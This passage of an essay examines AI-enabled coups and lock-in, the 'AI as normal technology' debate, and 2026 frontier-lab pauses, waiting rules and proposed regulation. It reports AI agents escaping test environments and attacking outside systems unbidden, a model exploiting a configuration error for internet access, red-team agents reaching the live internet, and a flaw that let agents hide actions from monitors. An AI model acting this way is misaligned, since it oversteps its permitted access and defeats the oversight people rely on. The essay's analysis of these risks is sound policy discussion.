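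Machines could also strengthen the check that Forethought fears losing. An army of robots that reliably refused illegal orders would be harder to misuse than an army of frightened conscripts. Forethought wants developers to train their systems to follow the law, test them for secret loyalties and share their abilities with several independent bodies. It wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. It thinks such measures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. The rules would restrain the same leaders who would have to accept them, but Forethought argues that these leaders have a reason to agree while none of them knows who would otherwise gain power.

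### Goals that last

Most regimes eventually change because their leaders die, their successors want something else, or someone defeats them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could protect a regime against all three. They claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and an institution that pursues them for millions of years or longer.

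Their argument begins with the fact that people can copy software exactly. A computer can keep several copies of each digit and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing in a year, and the computer repairs errors annually. The majority would then be wrong about three times in a million with three copies, and about once in a hundred million with five.

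Even if a text is preserved, somebody has to decide what it means in cases its writers never imagined, as French courts have done with the Civil Code for two centuries. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole AI minds that understand the original goals. Later officials could consult an unchanged copy in hard cases. If a working system began to drift from those goals, they could compare it with the original and reset it.

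The institution would also need AI systems to enforce its decisions, spare copies in many places in case of disaster, and enough power to defeat any rival. Finnveden and colleagues think it could get that power if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. A single dominant country or group might do the same without others' agreement. Forethought likewise warns that the leaders of a successful coup might keep power indefinitely by using AI to pursue their goals.

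MacAskill took up this argument in his 2025 essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He thinks there is a fair chance that the effects of some choices made within the lifetimes of people now alive will not fade, though many people assume they will because the effects of most past choices have. He points to AI-enforced institutions, much longer lives for those in power, and the ability to choose the values of new beings, whether human or artificial. These are a better reason to expect later rigidity than his comparison of history to molten glass. Slaveholders, by contrast, had no means of stopping later generations from changing their minds.

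The technical argument seems strong for random errors but weaker for mistakes in the original design, because comparing three copies of a badly written instruction won't reveal a mistake they all share. An AI system that never changes may also fail to cope when the world does, while one that learns may drift from its original goals. Resetting the system would remove the drift but also erase some of what it had learned.

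Competition is a larger obstacle. Dafoe's theory suggests that a society with fixed goals would have to adapt or lose ground if its neighbours could adapt, as Tokugawa Japan did. Lock-in on this scale therefore depends on one group dominating the rest or on everyone agreeing not to compete, so it matters a great deal whether a short lead can become a decisive one.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known opposing account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so they expect it to have large effects, but over decades. They accept that AI methods may keep improving indefinitely, but reject the premise that better methods quickly give anyone more power.

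"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing a method from building a useful product, and both from getting people and organisations to change how they work. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours to beat any human. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took them more than twenty years. A mistake on a real road can kill someone, so they could let the cars attempt only slightly harder driving each time.

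Testing can also mislead. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, partly because it took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this make people slow to trust AI with important decisions, and that this caution is justified.

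If this is correct, a company whose AI doubled in skill every month would not double its wealth or military strength every month. Garfinkel's 2023 chapter on general-purpose technologies supports this view, but he allowed that AI could eventually matter as much as farming or industrialisation did.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on the speed of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, disputes the view that adoption is already very fast. In one survey, a majority of American doctors said they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe their notes. Only about 12 per cent in 2024 said they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before.

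The two sides differ most over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes coding agents that already write and edit entire files, and warns that full self-improvement might make it easier for people to lose control. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They also argued that it would not remove the main obstacles, which lie in hospitals, roads, laws and habits, but they conceded in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it.

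Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a middle position, arguing that AI self-improvement is real but will not lead to a sudden takeoff. It also notes that two or three laboratories are becoming an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Power over AI could therefore become concentrated even without a takeoff.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI. The supervisors could presumably still refuse an order, as Napoleon's marshals did. But the analysis explicitly excludes military AI, where the argument about coups is strongest. A commander can order an army to adopt a machine without waiting for millions of customers to want one. Even so, armed forces can be slow to adopt new technology, as the US Navy was with radio.

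Slow adoption offers less protection against attackers. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that someone who wants to cause harm does not have to reorganise a company first. For protection, the two rely instead on better defences across society. They also doubt that anyone could keep powerful AI to themselves. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and they think a hostile government could match the best systems within months.

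This makes a long monopoly less likely, but a short one could still be decisive. A lag of a few months would make little difference to a rival if AI strengthened its owner by 2 per cent a year, but it might decide a war if AI doubled its owner's strength every month. Kokotajlo could therefore accept Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of how long copying takes and still disagree with them about how much the delay matters.

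Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Forethought more on policy than on what AI will do. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because this would concentrate power. Forethought also warns against a single centralised project unless it is needed to reduce some other risk. That exception could be important, because a government that feared terrorists with AI might decide it applied.

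### Foresight and aims

An early winner with machines that obeyed it would still have to predict the effects of its orders. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast, *What 2026 looks like*. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its effects on society were not even in the right direction overall, as he later conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor were surprised by some developments too. Few people expected, for example, that some users would develop delusions after long conversations with flattering chatbots.

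AI might also improve foresight. Forethought expects advanced systems to surpass people at strategic planning, but Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. They also decline to describe the world beyond the first few decades of advanced AI, comparing this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers. If they are right, Finnveden and colleagues' institution could pursue its goals for a million years even though its founders foresaw only the first few decades.

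Even with better forecasts, early winners could still pursue bad goals. Napoleon knew roughly what he was doing when he restored slavery in Guadeloupe in 1802. With an army that never refused orders or caught yellow fever, he might have restored it in Saint-Domingue as well. His Civil Code of 1804 required wives to obey their husbands, and French legislators could later end that duty only because he had no way to bind future generations to his wishes.

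## What leading AI companies have been able to steer so far

The people who run today's leading AI companies can decide when to train a model, when to release it and what to ask of governments. They have rivals close behind them, and neither they nor anyone else yet has an army that never refuses orders. In 2026 several of these leaders tried to slow AI down, partly because AI agents at more than one company had escaped from tests and attacked outside computer systems that nobody had told them to attack.

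### How much time a lead buys

A company that slows down alone uses up its lead. If it is three months ahead and waits three months, its rivals catch up, and it then has no more say over the most advanced models than they do.

Leads in AI are short. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He was explaining why he considered a six-week delay "very substantial", which gave him a reason to stress how short leads are, but that autumn's releases support him. In September the newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that other companies would find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. By 18 November Google had released four Gemini 4 models in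 about a month, and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. Google's own claim about one index does not prove that it led overall, but the company was clearly not far behind.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers spent the time making models do what people intend. No company has a lead that long. He estimated that all the American companies together could wait six to twelve months before Chinese companies caught up, and that a longer delay would require slowing China too.

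### What companies did alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, once included a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Amodei also objects to rigid promises on the grounds that nobody can write good ones in advance. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalled that requirements that mattered very little could take up 95 per cent of the company's compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were missing from its list. He cites Collingridge's dilemma about foresight, which is a good reason to revise a list of tests but a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, because a company can decide to stop without knowing exactly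 which danger it will face.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI did hold back several times that year:

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September |
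| Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Still on hold at the end of November |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety during its August pause. OpenAI paused again in September after another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account that the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training.

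Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company also shelved the successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because the new model did worse in safety tests.

Anthropic's delay was longer, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to security and monitoring, and was moving over a hundred more employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admits they will make up for part of the delay.

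These pauses come close to meeting all four conditions for steering if they are judged as attempts to improve the companies' own security. The companies could have gone on training, they controlled their own computers, they knew roughly what they were looking for, and the repairs should outlast the pauses. The pauses did much less to slow AI. Six weeks is about 12 per cent of the shorter period that Amodei wanted, and the delay has no lasting effect on the industry's pace if other companies carry on.

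### The 14-day rule

Amodei worries most about recursive self-improvement with no human involvement. He thinks today's models cannot do this but may be able to soon. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in November that AI was already helping Anthropic improve its models nearly twice as fast.

Anthropic therefore adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend. He compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from getting out of control.

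A simplified example shows what such a rule would do. Suppose that each model does nearly all the work of building the next, so that nobody can begin a new model until the last one is available for research. The number of new models a year would be:

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 3.8 |

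The 14-day wait slows the first company by about 10 per cent and the last by two-thirds. The shorter wait would limit AI to 26 generations a year, and the longer one to four, however quickly AI learned to build its successors. The example exaggerates the effect, because a real company could keep using its older models during the wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the rule is hopelessly inadequate. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's September plan was like slowing to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that AI might need only six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, compared with about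 a year and a half for six waits of 90 days.

Häggström seems right about the rule's present effect, which is close to the table's 10 per cent. But Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, and its main value may be to show that a company can work under such a rule. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic is doing so. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research, which is exempt.

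### What needed rivals

Amodei wrote in 2025 that people could steer AI but not stop it, and by September 2026 he also wanted to slow it down. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. His September essay proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees and check whether it followed its own safety rules. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

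Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon said his company would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not stop the most dangerous feedback loop, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. It would also widen the gap in AI capabilities between a few companies and everyone else, which should worry anyone who fears an AI-enabled coup.

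Altman's reply is the best evidence for what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

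The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review in which METR and another organisation, Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

The evaluators also have less access than promised. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but reports that the companies have not shown evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Unlike the factory inspectors of 1833, the evaluators are there with the companies' permission, and a company that disliked their findings could presumably ask them to leave.

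Agreeing on how fast to develop AI is harder for companies than agreeing to admit visitors. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies stop at a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better. They would first have to agree on how to measure capability, and he suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of four means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options.

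OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2.0, though he does not know what they would be. He extrapolated this range and did not offer it as the proposed limit.

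Pachocki acknowledges two serious weaknesses in the measure. Companies test on different data, so their figures are not comparable. A company can also make a model more capable in later stages of training without changing the perplexity measured at the first stage. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore encourage companies to put their effort into the later stages, so Pachocki wants to combine it with other tests.

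Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want a limit on how far AI can surpass people, which would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They say they need their rivals because a company that slows down alone cannot tell whether the others are doing the same, and that OpenAI's September pause weakened its competitive position. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The American plan of 1946 for controlling the atomic bomb specified all these things and still failed. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common one, but no companies had announced an agreement on a limit by the end of November.

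### What needed governments

Some agreements between companies may be illegal without government help. Amodei says the kinds of coordination that would slow AI most are sometimes "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

Employees had asked for government help before he did. In July more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter calling on the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The AI Daily Brief (2026) lists reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signers asked for the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, which probably made the letter easier for the companies to support. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with rules inside the United States instead of waiting for an international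 agreement.

The companies have had some success in influencing state laws. Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois on what AI companies must disclose about their safety practices. These laws required little extra work from a company that already published most of this information. Even so, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with the California law and kept a separate policy that it actually follows.

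By June, Anthropic had decided that disclosure was not enough. Amodei's essay that month proposed regulating advanced models like aircraft. Outside experts would have to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its proposals, adds that Congress should override state laws only if it passes a federal law at least as strong.

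President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It therefore spread part of the first step to more companies, but did not give any regulator the power that Amodei's June essay had asked for.

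China was no more receptive. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. It had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei still wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The American and Chinese governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

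In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Outsiders would test models and audit the companies, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also impose the waiting period and some control over the general pace of progress. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Although he had run one of the leading companies and won public support from his main rivals over the past year, he still needed Congress for most of what he wanted.

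### Self-interest

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that people can change AI's course. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race. A slowdown that applied to every company would benefit the leader, because rivals would have fewer chances to overtake it.

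Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, dislikes the remedy for different reasons. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also argues that the rules would keep newcomers out because only established companies could afford the lawyers needed to comply. The proposed tests apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, so this second objection is weaker for most start-ups than for a company trying to join the leaders, which would have to pay for compliance just as it began to compete with them.

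Tech Trenches doubts the six-week delay itself. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and nobody outside will see training begin. In October, the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow it down and reduce its revenue. Eleven days after its shares began trading, it presented the same delay as an act of leadership. The share price rose by 7 or 8 per cent that morning, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

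The prospectus is some evidence in Anthropic's favour. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something. A delay that applies only to Anthropic is also harder to explain by self-interest than a call for laws that bind everyone. But it was a small sacrifice compared with holding back Mythos for four months, which Amodei says probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. The delay also did not stop Anthropic from selling new products, since it released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

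The slave trade bill of 1806 passed partly because its supporters presented it as a way to hurt Napoleon, which suggests that motives matter less if the rules are good. An AI company's motives matter more while the only rules are promises that it can change, as Anthropic did in February.

### Whether competition will undo it

Alberto accepts that Amodei's worries are sincere but expects the plan to fail, because both Trump and the Chinese government want to win. Google's behaviour partly supports his view. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", and in the next two months it released its four Gemini models. The releases show that Anthropic's restraint had not made Google wait, but Google had presumably trained the models before Anthropic announced its delay, so they do not show how it would respond to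 an agreement.

Investors add to the pressure. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that companies calling for a slower pace were still raising large sums to build more capable systems. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, and its new shareholders may be less patient with delays than its founders are.

Competition has not removed all restraint, although Dafoe's theory might lead people to expect that it would. OpenAI shelved a finished model while Google and Anthropic were close behind it, and both leading companies let outsiders inspect them. But these steps required the companies to give up only weeks or trade secrets, not their place among the leaders. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. If it extended the delay by a year while the others kept training, it would fall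 behind its American rivals and probably some Chinese ones too, based on his figures.
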